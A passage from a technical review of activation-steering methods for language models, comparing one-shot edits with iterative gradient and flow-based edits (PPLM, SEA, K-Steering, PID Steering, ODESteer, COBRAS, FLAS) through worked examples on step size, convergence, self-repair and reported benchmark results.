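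Yoshida and Gimpel (2021), in *Reconsidering the Past*, edit the same cache without a classifier. Their score is the probability the language model gives to the text it is processing. After each window of 10 to 25 tokens, they compare the model's predictions with the tokens that came next, backpropagate the error to the cached vectors, and let later tokens use the edited versions. The edit can add information that was unavailable when the vectors were first computed, as when the end of a sentence shows that an earlier word was a verb.

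In a sentiment classification test with GPT-2-XL, the prompt contained a few solved examples. With two examples, one gradient step per window raised accuracy from 53.9% to 59.5%, and two steps raised it to 64.0%. With eight examples, one step raised accuracy from 58.4% to 70.2%, and a second step made no difference. A longer prompt has more windows, so it already provides more gradient steps.

### A likelihood combined with a prior

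PPLM adds its fluency penalty to a classifier's score as a practical fix. Wang, Ma and Xu (2026) derive a similar combination from probability theory in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*. They wanted base models, which have only been trained to predict text, to write out their reasoning before answering a question.

They looked for the most probable hidden state h, given that the model is reasoning step by step. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to the product of two others. The likelihood is the probability that a response with hidden state h shows reasoning, which a small classifier f(h) estimates. The prior is the probability of h before taking the goal into account, and they model it as a Gaussian centred on the original state h₀. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the loop maximises

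log f(h) − (λ/2)‖h − h₀‖²

The first term pulls the state towards reasoning, and the second pulls it back to where it started. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

In a simple example, the hidden state is a single number, h₀ = −2, and the classifier f is a sigmoid, so f(h₀) is 0.12. With λ = 0.01, the two pulls balance near h = 2.95, where f is 0.95. With λ = 0.1, they balance near h = 0.9, where f is 0.71. A loop with a target of 0.9 would stop before the balance point in the first case, but in the second, gradient steps alone would never reach the target. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern in real hidden states, where the classifier's output levelled off at lower values once λ exceeded 0.1.

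Before the model generates each token, the method checks the classifier's output. If the output is at least 0.5, the method leaves the hidden state unchanged. Otherwise it adjusts the state in up to 200 steps, stopping as soon as the output passes 0.9. The steps shrink as the output approaches this target, and each includes random noise to help the search escape local maxima. The method repeats this in the half of the model's layers where the classifiers are most accurate.

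The classifiers need far less data than RE-Control's value function. Wang and colleagues trained them for mathematics on 2,000 question–response pairs, which GPT-4 had labelled as reasoning or direct answers. Mistral-7B generated all the responses, but the researchers also used the same pairs to train classifiers on the hidden states of the other three models.

The iterative edit raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 11.3% to 18.2%. The best of five one-shot edits reached 16.8%. On MultiArith, an easier set, Gemma-7B rose from 30.6% to 45.1%, compared with 40.6% for the best one-shot edit. Qwen1.5-4B, which already solved 49.3% of GSM8K, gained only two percentage points.

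The one-shot vectors in this comparison all had a strength of 1. Wang and colleagues varied the strength for one of them, but it still fell short at its best setting. They did not compare the method with the obvious simpler alternative, a prompt that asks for reasoning steps.

### A reward on the whole response

Methods use value functions because a reward model can score only finished text. Another option is to draft the whole response and then revise all of it at once. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SEA.

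SEA edits logits, the scores for every vocabulary token that come out of the output head, so it is not a hidden-state edit in the strict sense. Logits are continuous, which lets the method change them gradually, whereas a word can only be swapped for another word. The loop begins with the logits of a response the model has already generated. In each step, SEA feeds the current version to two models. A reference model measures how probable the text is, and a reward model measures how good it is. The score is

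log π(y | x) + αr(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the reference model's probability, r is the reward, and α sets the reward's weight. SEA backpropagates through both models, moves the logits at every position along the gradient, and adds random noise. It turns the final logits into text and asks the language model to tidy up incomplete or repetitive sentences.

Gradient steps with added noise are called Langevin dynamics. The noise keeps the steps from getting stuck at a nearby peak of the score. With the right amount of noise and enough small steps, the method samples responses in proportion to the exponential of their score, so a response scoring 1 point higher appears about 2.7 times as often. SEA takes too few steps to guarantee these proportions.

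Yuan and colleagues tested SEA on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful responses to 66.0% of them. Best-of-64, which generates 64 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, reduced this to 43.9%. SEA reduced it to 5.6%, using four starting responses for each request.

The noise contributed little. Removing it raised the harmful rate only to 6.7%, or from 13.7% to 17.3% when SEA used a single starting response. Removing the reward from the gradient raised the rate to 19.6%, still far below 66.0%, so something other than the reward gradient must account for much of the improvement. Yuan and colleagues credit random exploration, and the final tidying step may also have helped.

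Kanai and colleagues use a reward for the whole response, with no gradient or value function. Their method samples sets of random vectors, adds each set to the last hidden state at every position, and generates a complete response with each. It then averages the vectors, giving more weight to those whose responses received higher rewards, samples new vectors around that average, and repeats. Like the method of Entesari and colleagues, it searches for vectors at inference time.

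### What the loop costs

The methods differ in how many gradient steps they take and in what each step has to pass through:

| Method | Gradient passes through | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed vector | Nothing | None |
| RE-Control | Small value network | A set number per token, tuned on held-out prompts |
| *Pref-CTRL* | Small value network | 100 per token |
| Wang and colleagues | Small classifier | Up to 200 per token in each edited layer |
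| PPLM | Language model | 3 to 10 per token |
| SEA | Reference model and reward model | 10 or 50 per response in timing tests |

Each gradient step through the language model takes about one forward and one backward pass. PPLM takes 3 to 10 steps per token, which adds roughly 6 to 20 passes, plus a final forward pass with the edited cache. A one-shot edit needs only the forward pass that generation already requires.

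When the loop goes only through a small network, the slowdown varies by model. Kong and colleagues ran Vicuna-7B on the HH-RLHF test prompts in 0.60 hours without edits, 0.65 hours with a fixed vector and 0.85 hours with RE-Control, which uses such a loop. For Falcon-7B, the times were 0.67, 0.56 and 1.93 hours, so RE-Control took more than three times as long as the fixed vector. RE-Control was still much faster than controlled decoding, which uses a reward estimate to compare candidate tokens. The quicker version of controlled decoding took 32 hours with Vicuna and 48 with Falcon.

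Wang and colleagues measured about 0.04 seconds per token for unedited generation with Mistral-7B, 0.11 for adding a vector and 0.33 for their optimisation. Adding a few thousand numbers takes very little computation compared with the billions of multiplications in a forward pass, so most of the vector's extra time probably comes from the software that applies it. The optimised answers were also longer, averaging 68 tokens compared with 32 for the vector and 16 for the unedited model, which further increases the time per question. Some of that increase comes from writing out reasoning, and would occur with any method that led the model to do so.

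Memory matters most when the gradient goes through a large model. Yoshida and Gimpel's optimiser keeps running averages for every cached vector, which for GPT-2-XL take about 1.2 megabytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for the longest input. In Yuan and colleagues' tests with an 8-billion-parameter model on two graphics processors, SEA used 34 to 48 gigabytes on each, compared with 28 for best-of-64. SEA took 4.7 to 9.2 seconds per response, and best-of-64 took 7.3. SEA can be as fast as best-of-64 because its steps update every position in parallel, while RE-Control and PPLM must finish one token's loop before starting the next.

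## How do step size and the number of steps cause convergence or overshoot?

Smaller steps follow the intended path more closely when the direction of an edit changes along the way. If the score has a peak, the step size also determines whether repeated steps settle on it, oscillate around it or move away from it. These effects are easy to confuse because adding steps often also increases the total distance moved.

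### Following a curved path

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, x and y, and the edit's direction at every point is (1, x). Then x rises at a rate of 1, and y rises at a rate equal to the current value of x. The state starts at (0, 0) and the strength is T = 2. If the state followed the direction continuously, it would be at (t, t²/2) after time t, so the exact endpoint is (2, 2).

A one-shot edit uses only the direction at the start, (1, 0), so it ends at (2, 0) and misses the whole rise in the second entry. Two steps of size 1 lead first to (1, 0), where the direction is (1, 1), and then to (2, 1). Four steps of size 0.5 end at (2, 1.5).

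The errors are therefore 2, 1 and 0.5. During a step of length s, the true rate of the second entry grows by s while the method holds it fixed, so the step falls short by s²/2. With N steps of length T/N, the total shortfall is

N × (T/N)²/2 = T²/(2N)

Doubling the number of steps N halves the error, and doubling the edit's strength T without adding steps quadruples it. Other smooth direction fields have a different constant, but the error is still proportional to T²/N once the steps are small. A weak edit therefore already has a small error, and splitting it into more steps helps little.

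This way of following a path is Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation. Zhao and colleagues point out that adding a steering vector amounts to a single Euler step. Their method takes ten steps of T/10 and rescales the gradient to length 1 at each step, so the path has length T however many steps there are. They used T from 3 to 6 for Mistral and Llama models and from 20 to 23 for Falcon. Varying the number of steps while holding T fixed isolates the discretisation error. In their tests, extra steps improved results only slightly, and the gain soon levelled off.

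### Climbing to a peak

Now suppose the hidden state is a single number a, which starts at 0, and the score is −(a − 1)². The score is highest at a = 1. Its gradient is 2(1 − a), or twice the remaining error, so a step of size η gives

1 − a′ = (1 − 2η)(1 − a)

Every step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 2η.

| Step size η | Error multiplier | State after each of the first four steps |
|---|---|---|
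| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.60, 0.64, 1.22, 0.87 |
| 1.1 | −1.2 | 2.20, −0.44, 2.73, −1.07 |

With η = 0.1, the state approaches the peak slowly, reaching 0.89 after ten steps. With η = 0.5, it arrives in one step. With η = 0.8, it overshoots to 1.6, then settles at the peak in shrinking swings. With η = 1.1, the swings grow with each step.

The loop converges when the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which here means a step size between 0 and 1. Within that range, more steps bring the state closer to the peak. At a step size of exactly 1, the state alternates between 2 and 0 indefinitely, and above 1, each step moves it farther from the peak.

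A step that overshoots can still improve the score. With η = 0.8, the first step goes past the peak but raises the score from −1 to −0.36, whereas with η = 1.1 it lowers the score to −1.44. If the state followed this gradient continuously, it would approach 1 without passing it, so the overshoot comes entirely from the step size.

The limit on step size depends on how sharply the score curves. If the gradient falls by c for every unit the state moves, the multiplier is 1 − cη and the loop converges when η is below 2/c. In the example, c is 2. A real hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and c can differ between them, so a step size close to the limit for one direction can converge very slowly in another. Suppose one direction has c = 2 and another has c = 0.02. The step size must be below 1 for the first direction to converge. At η = 0.5, the error in that direction vanishes in one step,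 but the error in the second shrinks by only 1% per step, and 37% of it remains after 100 steps.

### Fixed-length steps, decay and stopping rules

An ordinary gradient step gets shorter near a smooth peak because the gradient does. If a method rescales the gradient to a fixed length, its steps no longer get shorter. With steps of 0.3, the state in the example goes to 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, then alternates between 0.9 and 1.2. Once it is alternating, it ends 0.1 from the peak after an even number of steps and 0.2 from the peak after an odd number.

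Zhao and colleagues also use steps of a fixed length. But when they plotted the score along the paths of 100 randomly chosen hidden states from TruthfulQA, it kept rising over the whole distance they used.

The usual remedy is step-size decay, which makes each step shorter than the last. If the first step is 0.3 and each later step is 80% as long as the one before, the state first passes 1 on the fifth step, at about 1.01. It still crosses the peak after that, but the swings shrink. If the decay is too fast, the state stops short of the peak. For example, if each step is half as long as the last, the steps can never add up to more than 0.6, well short of 1. Dividing 0.3 by the step number gives steps of 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and so on, which avoid this problem because their sum has no upper limit, but they take 16 steps to reach 1.

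A stopping rule can also end the loop before it starts to oscillate. In the fixed-length example, a rule that accepts any state within 0.15 of the peak would stop at 0.9, on the third step. Another rule checks the score after each step and, if it has fallen, undoes the step and tries half the size. Starting with η = 1.1, this rule would reject the move to 2.2, try η = 0.55 and reach 1.1, where the score is −0.01. Both rules depend only on the edit's own score, so neither will stop the loop in time if the score keeps rising while the text gets worse.

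### K-Steering

In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) report the clearest published sweep over both step size and number of steps. Their method, K-Steering, pushes a model towards several styles at once and away from others. They tested it on two sets of questions they had generated with a language model. ToneBank has 1,184 questions that a model can answer in different tones, such as casual or expert. DebateMix has 978 debate questions suited to ten styles of argument, such as citing data or appealing to precedent.

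K-Steering's score comes from a classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units, which reads a hidden state and returns one number for each style. The loss is the average number for the unwanted styles minus the average for the wanted ones. The loop lowers this loss with a step size that shrinks over time:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ − αγᵏ∇L(hₖ)

Here α is the initial step size and γ is the decay rate. With γ = 0.9, ten steps have a combined size of about 6.5α, and the total can't exceed 10α however many steps are taken. The researchers trained the classifier on the last token's hidden state but edit every position in the text. Because the loss averages over positions, the algorithm as written moves each hidden state less in a longer text for the same α.

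The main comparison between K-Steering and contrastive activation addition used a single step at one layer. For each combination of styles, α was chosen by a 12-round binary search for the largest value at which GPT-4o-mini still judged the text coherent. A separate classifier at the model's last layer then measured how much the edit raised the probability of the wanted styles. With one wanted style, K-Steering raised it more than contrastive activation addition in every case, by 0.17 to 0.56 compared with 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the model and dataset.

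With two or three wanted styles, K-Steering's advantage was much smaller. Its gains with three styles were all below 0.1, and with two styles on Mistral-7B the fixed vector did better, at 0.12 against 0.09. A language model that compared the texts picked the same winner as the classifier in 10 of 15 cases, even though the researchers had chosen the style combinations with the largest differences in classifier scores. On a small set of general-knowledge questions, K-Steering's average accuracy matched the unedited model's to three decimal places in all six tests, while the fixed vector reduced accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points.

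One-step K-Steering computes its gradient at the hidden state, so the direction it uses depends on that state. Its advantage over a fixed vector therefore does not come from iteration.

Oozeer and colleagues tested 12 step sizes from 0.2 to 4.6 at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B, each with one to ten steps. GPT-4o-mini compared the text before and after editing and rated the strength of each edit from 0 to 5. The steering score was the share of successful edits multiplied by their average strength divided by 5. Incoherent text counted as a failure with strength 0.

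In the results for steering towards citing data and away from straw-man arguments, the score was still rising after ten steps for step sizes up to 1. For step sizes between 1 and 3, it peaked within a few steps, and the best results came from two steps of size 2.6 or 3.0. Above 3, coherence quickly broke down and the score fell to zero.

This looks like the pattern in the table for −(a − 1)², but the cause is probably different. K-Steering's classifier uses units that output either zero or a weighted sum, and the loss uses its raw outputs. The resulting score is made of flat pieces joined at their edges, so it need not have a peak to overshoot. The sweep also let the total distance grow with the number of steps. Ten steps of 0.2 can move a hidden state much farther than one, so the improvement may simply come from a stronger edit. This could also explain the collapse at large step sizes,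 since hidden states far from their normal range tend to produce poor text. Separating the effect of step count from that of total distance would require comparing, say, two steps of 3 with one step of 6, but the largest single step in this sweep was 4.6.

Oozeer and colleagues also report the best settings for six pairs of debate styles, and conclude that several small steps can match one large one:

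| Towards / away from | One step: α | Score | Several steps: α × steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof / reductio | 4.2 | 0.80 | 1.0 × 7 | 0.80 |
| Burden of proof / straw man | 9.4 | 0.72 | 1.0 × 8 | 0.79 |
| Citing data / reductio | 3.4 | 0.80 | 0.6 × 8 | 0.80 |
| Precedent / burden of proof | 3.8 | 0.81 | 0.6 × 6 | 0.77 |
| Reductio / analogy | 10.2 | 0.80 | 1.8 × 3 | 0.63 |
| Reductio / concession | 6.2 | 0.59 | 0.6 × 7 | 0.57 |

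The one-step and multi-step results appear to come from editing different sets of layers. The one-step experiments edit every layer of the residual stream, using a classifier trained on layer 14. The paper describes the multi-step experiments as taking place on layer 14. A difference between the columns could therefore come from the number of steps or the number of layers.

Even taken at face value, the table shows no advantage from extra steps. The average score is 0.75 with one step and 0.73 with several, while a fixed vector added at every layer averaged 0.78 on the same six pairs. For the runs with several steps, α times the number of steps ranges from 3.6 to 8, which falls within the single-step range of 3.4 to 10.2. We would expect this if the total push mattered more than the number of steps it was divided into, although decay and changes in the gradient's length make these products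 only a rough guide.

The best step size also depended strongly on the layer. For one pair of styles, it was 0.7 at layer 4, 1.0 at layer 7, 4.5 at layer 14 and 25 at layer 27. Part of the reason may be that hidden states usually grow in magnitude as layers add to them, so the same step is a smaller relative change at later layers.

### Correcting from layer to layer

Methods that make one correction per layer can also converge or overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues analyse this case with control theory, which studies how to keep a system at a target, as a thermostat does with temperature. Their method, PID Steering, is named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms it combines. Each "time step" is a layer of the model, and the error e is the difference of means at that layer.

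They describe ordinary steering as proportional control, because it corrects by a multiple Kₚ of the current error. Each layer then transforms what remains and adds a disturbance, which arises because individual examples don't all behave like the average. In a simplified version where the error is one number, the layer passes on the remainder unchanged and the disturbance is always 0.3, the next error is

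e′ = (1 − Kₚ)e + 0.3

The factor 1 − Kₚ plays the same role as 1 − 2η in the earlier example, so the error settles if Kₚ is between 0 and 2, though not at zero. A larger gain leaves less error but causes more oscillation. With Kₚ = 0.5, the error levels off at 0.6. With Kₚ = 1, each correction removes the whole error, but the next layer adds another 0.3. With Kₚ = 1.5, the error levels off at 0.2 after swinging from 1 to −0.2 and then to 0.4.

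The integral term removes the leftover error by adding the sum of all past errors, multiplied by a constant Kᵢ. While an error persists, the sum grows and the correction gets stronger. The correction can then stay large enough to cancel the disturbance even when the current error is zero.

The same sum causes overshoot. Suppose Kₚ = 1, Kᵢ = 0.5 and the first error is 1. The errors at the following layers are 0.3, −0.2, −0.35, −0.25 and −0.075, before eventually settling at zero. Cancelling the disturbance requires a sum of 0.6, but the sum has reached 1.3 by the time the error changes sign. Only negative errors can reduce the sum, so the state stays past the target for several layers.

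The derivative term responds to the change in the error since the previous layer. When the error is falling quickly, this term weakens the correction. Adding it to the example with a gain of 0.2 reduces the largest overshoot from 0.35 to 0.28.

How much the derivative term reduces overshoot depends on the other gains. With Kₚ = 0.5 and Kᵢ = 0.2, the largest overshoot is about 0.30 with or without the term, because slowing the error's fall also gives the sum of past errors more time to build up. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the derivative term does not increase the first overshoot if its gain is small enough. However, their proof compares the controllers with and without the term from the same state just before the peak, and in a full run the term would already have changed the earlier errors.

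They first tested the theory on an untrained model with 150 layers and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, tracking how much of the error still pointed in its original direction. Under proportional control, this quantity levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term brought it to zero, but only after it overshot well below zero. Adding the derivative term made the overshoot much smaller.

They then used the method to reduce toxic language in completions of 1,000 prompts. A classifier labelled this share of the completions toxic, averaged over ten runs:

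| Steering vectors | Gemma2-2B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17% | 5.80% |
| Difference of means at each layer | 1.12% | 1.78% |
| The same, computed with earlier edits in place | 0.68% | 1.21% |
| The same, with integral and derivative terms | 0.51% | 0.72% |

Most of the improvement came from steering at all, and some came from taking earlier edits into account. The further improvement from adding the integral and derivative terms was no larger than the variation between runs. Scores from a large language model acting as judge gave clearer support for the two terms, with toxicity falling from 3.7% to 3.4% for Gemma and from 5.7% to 4.9% for Llama. Adding them hardly changed general knowledge. When the researchers varied the gains for Gemma, toxicity fell sharply as the integral gain rose from 0 to 0.05, then levelled off. Higher integral gains could make the results unstable, but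 a small derivative gain prevented this.

The researchers also applied PID Steering to an image generator. At medium strengths, it produced a stronger cyberpunk or steampunk style than steering with the difference of means alone, but the images matched their prompts slightly less well.

Nguyen and colleagues describe their method in terms of feedback, but they compute the errors from averages over training examples, which gives a fixed vector for each layer. The correction therefore stays the same even if a particular prompt leads to an unusually large error.

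### When later layers undo an edit

A loop can converge perfectly at one layer and still affect the output less than its score suggests, because later layers may partly cancel the change. Researchers call this self-repair, and first noticed it when deleting parts of a model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate, and that late layers tended to reduce the score of the highest-scoring token.

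McGrath and colleagues saw language models compensate for disabled parts even when they had been trained without randomly switching parts off, a method that might be expected to teach compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to individual attention heads and to text from across the models' training data. The compensation was incomplete and varied considerably between heads.

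In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for a simpler mechanism than the model detecting damage and activating a backup. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the signal for the answer. They gradually varied that signal from its normal value through zero, which deletes it, to its reverse, and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the answer.

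For 68 of them, the contribution changed linearly with the signal. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which push against the signal even in the unedited model. When the signal weakens, they push back less, which looks like repair. Lines fitted at three signal levels also predicted the contributions at intermediate levels, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. A backup that switched on only after serious damage would have produced a flat line followed by a jump. We can't infer how common counterweights are in general, because Ahmad and colleagues selected the components for their links to words about truth and falsehood.

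If steering vectors meet the same kind of opposition, a stronger one-shot edit can compensate. Suppose later layers cancel 30% of any edit. An edit of strength 1 then has a net effect of 0.7, and a strength of about 1.43 restores the intended effect. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response levelled off beyond a full reversal of the signal, so this calculation would fail for very large edits.

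Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, describe a less gradual kind of correction. They compared hidden states from real text with artificial vectors that had the same average and correlations between entries. The artificial vectors tended to shrink in the layers just after they were inserted, where real ones normally grow. After more layers, they grew at nearly the normal rate, which suggests that the model had moved them towards more typical states. The researchers also found that real hidden states lie in separate basins, regions where the layers draw nearby states together. The layers push states apart at the barrier between two basins.

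In this picture, steering works by moving a hidden state from one basin to another. An edit that stops short of the boundary may lose much of its effect, while the later layers reinforce an edit that crosses it. The distance needed varies between hidden states, so Finlayson and colleagues adjusted the strength for each input to land the state in the target basin. When they steered a model from English to Chinese, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens than a fixed strength did. As with the exact edit for a linear probe, the improvement came from choosing a better distance along a fixed direction.

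*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that steered models also sometimes correct themselves in the text, stopping partway through an answer, explicitly starting again and returning to the question while the steering is still on. Switching off a set of internal features linked to this behaviour reduced it by 25%. The experiments covered five models and edits at a single layer. They counted only cases where the model announced a new attempt, so they would have missed any recovery without an announcement.

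More steps at the same layer don't address self-repair if the score comes from a probe at that layer, because the probe doesn't measure how later layers respond. Oozeer and colleagues give self-repair as a reason for editing many layers at once, and Li and colleagues edited several layers of Othello-GPT for the same reason. Alternatively, the score can be based on the model's output, as in PPLM, so that it includes the effect of the later layers' response.

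## Do many steps control a model better than one?

An experiment that tests the effect of extra steps has to vary their number while keeping the rule for choosing the direction, and ideally the total distance, the same. The K-Steering sweep let the distance grow with the number of steps, so it can't separate the two effects. Two studies from 2026 come closer to this design, and their results seem to conflict. Ten steps are only slightly better than one in ODESteer, the method of Zhao and colleagues, but the second and third steps make a large difference in FLAS, which learns its directions with a neural network.

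### ODESteer: the same score with one step or ten

ODESteer uses the log-density ratio as its score but doesn't make the Gaussian assumption that would keep the gradient constant. It scales each hidden state to length 1 and computes 8,000 random features that approximate products of pairs of its entries. It then trains a logistic regression on these features to tell the two groups apart. Because the features approximate products, the score's gradient depends on the current state.

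Zhao and colleagues compared three edits. The first adds the weights of an ordinary linear probe as a fixed vector. The second takes one step of length T along the gradient of the non-linear score, and the third takes the usual ten steps. All three change the residual stream at the same layer of a given model.

The truthfulness score on TruthfulQA was the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, as judged by two fine-tuned Llama 2 models. For helpfulness, a reward model compared each answer with the unedited model's. For toxicity, an automatic classifier scored continuations of 500 toxic prompts, and lower scores are better.

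| Model | Edit | TruthfulQA (%) | Win rate (%) | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | Linear direction | 34.7 | 50.5 | 0.243 |
| | Non-linear, one step | 40.8 | 54.0 | 0.199 |
| | Non-linear, ten steps | 42.2 | 56.3 | 0.188 |
| Mistral-7B | Linear direction | 46.4 | 51.8 | 0.165 |
| | Non-linear, one step | 58.1 | 54.1 | 0.113 |
| | Non-linear, ten steps | 59.9 | 56.1 | 0.109 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | Linear direction | 54.4 | 51.0 | 0.185 |
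| | Non-linear, one step | 62.1 | 56.6 | 0.123 |
| | Non-linear, ten steps | 63.2 | 58.2 | 0.116 |

On TruthfulQA with LLaMA, changing the direction added 7.7 points and the extra steps added 1.1. Across the three models, the extra steps account for between an eighth and a fifth of the total gain over the linear direction. They account for more of the improvement in win rate, 22% to 47%, but this share is less certain because they added only about two points and win rates varied by two to three points between runs. This assumes the paper's error margins are fractions, since a single prompt out of 500 changes the win rate by 0.2 points. Ten steps did better in all nine comparisons, so the extra steps probably have a real but small effect.

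Both non-linear versions travel a total distance of T. If the ten-step path bends, it ends nearer to its starting point than the single step does, so its advantage can't come from moving the state farther. The comparison with the linear direction is also fair, because the researchers tried that direction at several strengths in the same range and reported the best. However, they don't describe choosing T separately for the one-step version, and a value that suits ten steps may not be the best for one.

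The Runge–Kutta method evaluates the direction four times per step and follows a curved path much more closely than Euler's method. Using it instead raised the TruthfulQA scores by only 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 points, so ten Euler steps were already accurate enough.

The choice of features may explain why the path is so easy to follow. The features approximate the kernel (0.1 x·y + 1)², a measure of similarity between two states x and y, which expands to 1 + 0.2 x·y + 0.01(x·y)². For states of length 1, the squared term is at most a twentieth as large as the linear term. Training can compensate by giving the squared terms larger weights, but the set-up favours a nearly linear score, whose gradient changes direction slowly.

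If so, it is less clear why the non-linear score gives a much better direction than the linear probe. The non-linear version also rescales the hidden states and passes them through random features, which the linear probe doesn't do. The comparison therefore shows that a better direction matters more than extra steps, but it doesn't show that non-linearity makes the direction better.

The one-step version on its own beat all eight rival methods in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. One of those rivals, RE-Control, takes repeated gradient steps through a value network, but repeating the steps can't make up for a score that suits the task poorly. On TruthfulQA, RE-Control scored 31.7, 40.0 and 47.0 on the three models, below the fixed linear direction each time, although it reduced toxicity more than that direction did.

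### The same test on a sphere

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, ran a similar test with a different rule for choosing the direction. Hidden states at a given layer all have nearly the same length, so their method, COBRAS, treats them as points on a sphere and moves them along arcs, which changes their direction but not their length. At each point, it pulls the state towards nearby wanted examples and pushes it away from nearby unwanted ones.

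They used one, two, five and ten steps with the same fitted rule and the same overall strength setting. The scores combine truthfulness and informativeness on TruthfulQA, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Unedited | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.1 | 37.3 | 39.9 | 39.0 | 38.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9 | 64.6 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 65.0 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 43.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.6 | 68.5 |

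Again, the first step brings most of the improvement. On Mistral, it adds 27.7 points and the other nine add 0.4.

Even these small gains may come partly from a weaker edit. With Falcon, going from one step to ten raised the share of informative answers from 73.7% to 80.4% and lowered the share of true ones from 60.5% to 55.9%. The extra steps moved both figures back towards those of the unedited model, which gives informative answers 96.5% of the time and true ones 32.1% of the time.

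This could happen because COBRAS steers less when the state already points in the wanted direction. It measures this with the cosine between the state and the difference of the group means (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 for opposite ones). At the default setting, the strength factor falls from 0.98 at a cosine of −0.1 to 0.02 at a cosine of 0.1. A single step uses the starting factor for the whole distance. If the method recalculates the factor after each small step, later steps shrink as the state turns, so the total movement is shorter. On LLaMA, though, informativeness rose by 4.6 points with almost no loss of truthfulness, which is harder to explain by weaker steering alone.

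### FLAS: learning where to move

ODESteer and COBRAS need examples with and without each property they steer. FLAS, short for flow-based activation steering, takes a written description of any concept instead. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, built it around a velocity field, a function that gives the direction and speed of movement at every point. Its inputs are the current hidden states h, the time t along the path, and the description c. The edit follows the field with Euler steps:

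hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

N is the number of steps and T, called the flow time, sets the strength.

The field is a neural network much like one extra transformer layer. First, an attention block brings in information from the description. A second does the same for earlier tokens, so the edit at one token can depend on those before it. A small network then processes each position separately. The velocity is the difference between the network's output and its input.

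To train the field, Jin and colleagues edit the hidden states in N steps, run the rest of the language model, and adjust the field so that the model gives a higher probability to a text showing the concept. They don't change the language model. They draw T at random between 0.5 and 2 so that the field works at different strengths. They also add a penalty when different concepts have similar velocities at the last step.

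### How AxBench scores an edit

Jin and colleagues tested FLAS on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark with thousands of concepts described in plain language, such as numerical references or expressions of duration. Most of the concepts are unrelated to the questions the model is asked. For example, the model might have to explain how to look after a wooden table while bringing in number formatting.

GPT-4o-mini gives each answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The final score is the harmonic mean:

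3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets a final score of 1.5, and one with 1, 2 and 1 gets 1.2. If any of the three scores is 0, the final score is 0, so a nonsensical answer gets 0 even if it includes plenty of the concept.

Prompting is the natural alternative to editing hidden states. AxBench has GPT-4o-mini write an instruction for each concept and adds it to the question. Until FLAS, no learned steering method had consistently outperformed these prompts.

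### What each additional step added to FLAS

The step-count test used Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model, with edits at layer 20 and T = 2. Each version of FLAS answered ten questions for each of 100 concepts that were not in its training data. Prompting scored 0.762.

| Steps (N) | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.837 | 0.790–0.884 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.928–1.010 |
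| 3 | 1.015 | 0.968–1.060 |
| 4 | 0.981 | 0.936–1.024 |
| 5 | 1.011 | 0.962–1.058 |
| 10 | 1.020 | 0.974–1.064 |

The second step added 0.133 to the score and the third added 0.045, both statistically significant gains. Scores show no clear trend after the third step. One step beat prompting, but the second and third steps accounted for 70% of the three-step version's lead over prompting.

Jin and colleagues then looked at the paths taken by the ten-step version. At T = 2 and T = 3, the late steps pointed in similar directions, with cosines above 0.7 with each other and below 0.25 with the early steps. The paths for all concepts began in roughly the same direction, bent sharply, and then separated towards a different region for each concept. After the bend, a larger T mainly moved the state farther along its concept's direction.

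They conclude that effective steering needs several steps and a curved path. But a path's shape doesn't determine whether a single step could reach its end. In the earlier example of the field (1, x), one Euler step from (0, 0) with T = 2 ends at (2, 0) instead of (2, 2). A network trained to make the whole edit in one step could output (1, 1) at the start instead, which would move the state straight to (2, 2). The single step fails only if the network can't compute the displacement in one pass.

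### Why the two studies disagree

ODESteer's test keeps the score fixed and changes only the number of steps in the edit. The FLAS test seems to use a separately trained network for each number of steps, N, because the FLAS paper describes the steps as shared between training and use and refers to separate saved models for N = 3 and N = 10. Extra steps in ODESteer can only reduce the error in following a given path, whereas in FLAS they can also change what the network learns to do.

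One such change is depth, because each FLAS step runs the network again on the previous step's result. The three-step version is effectively three layers deep, with the same weights in each layer. The two-step version has twice the computation of the one-step version as well as an extra change of direction. The researchers could have separated the effects of computation and direction by testing a one-step version with three blocks in a row, but they added blocks only to the three-step version. This made little difference, with two blocks scoring 1.009 and three scoring 0.996.

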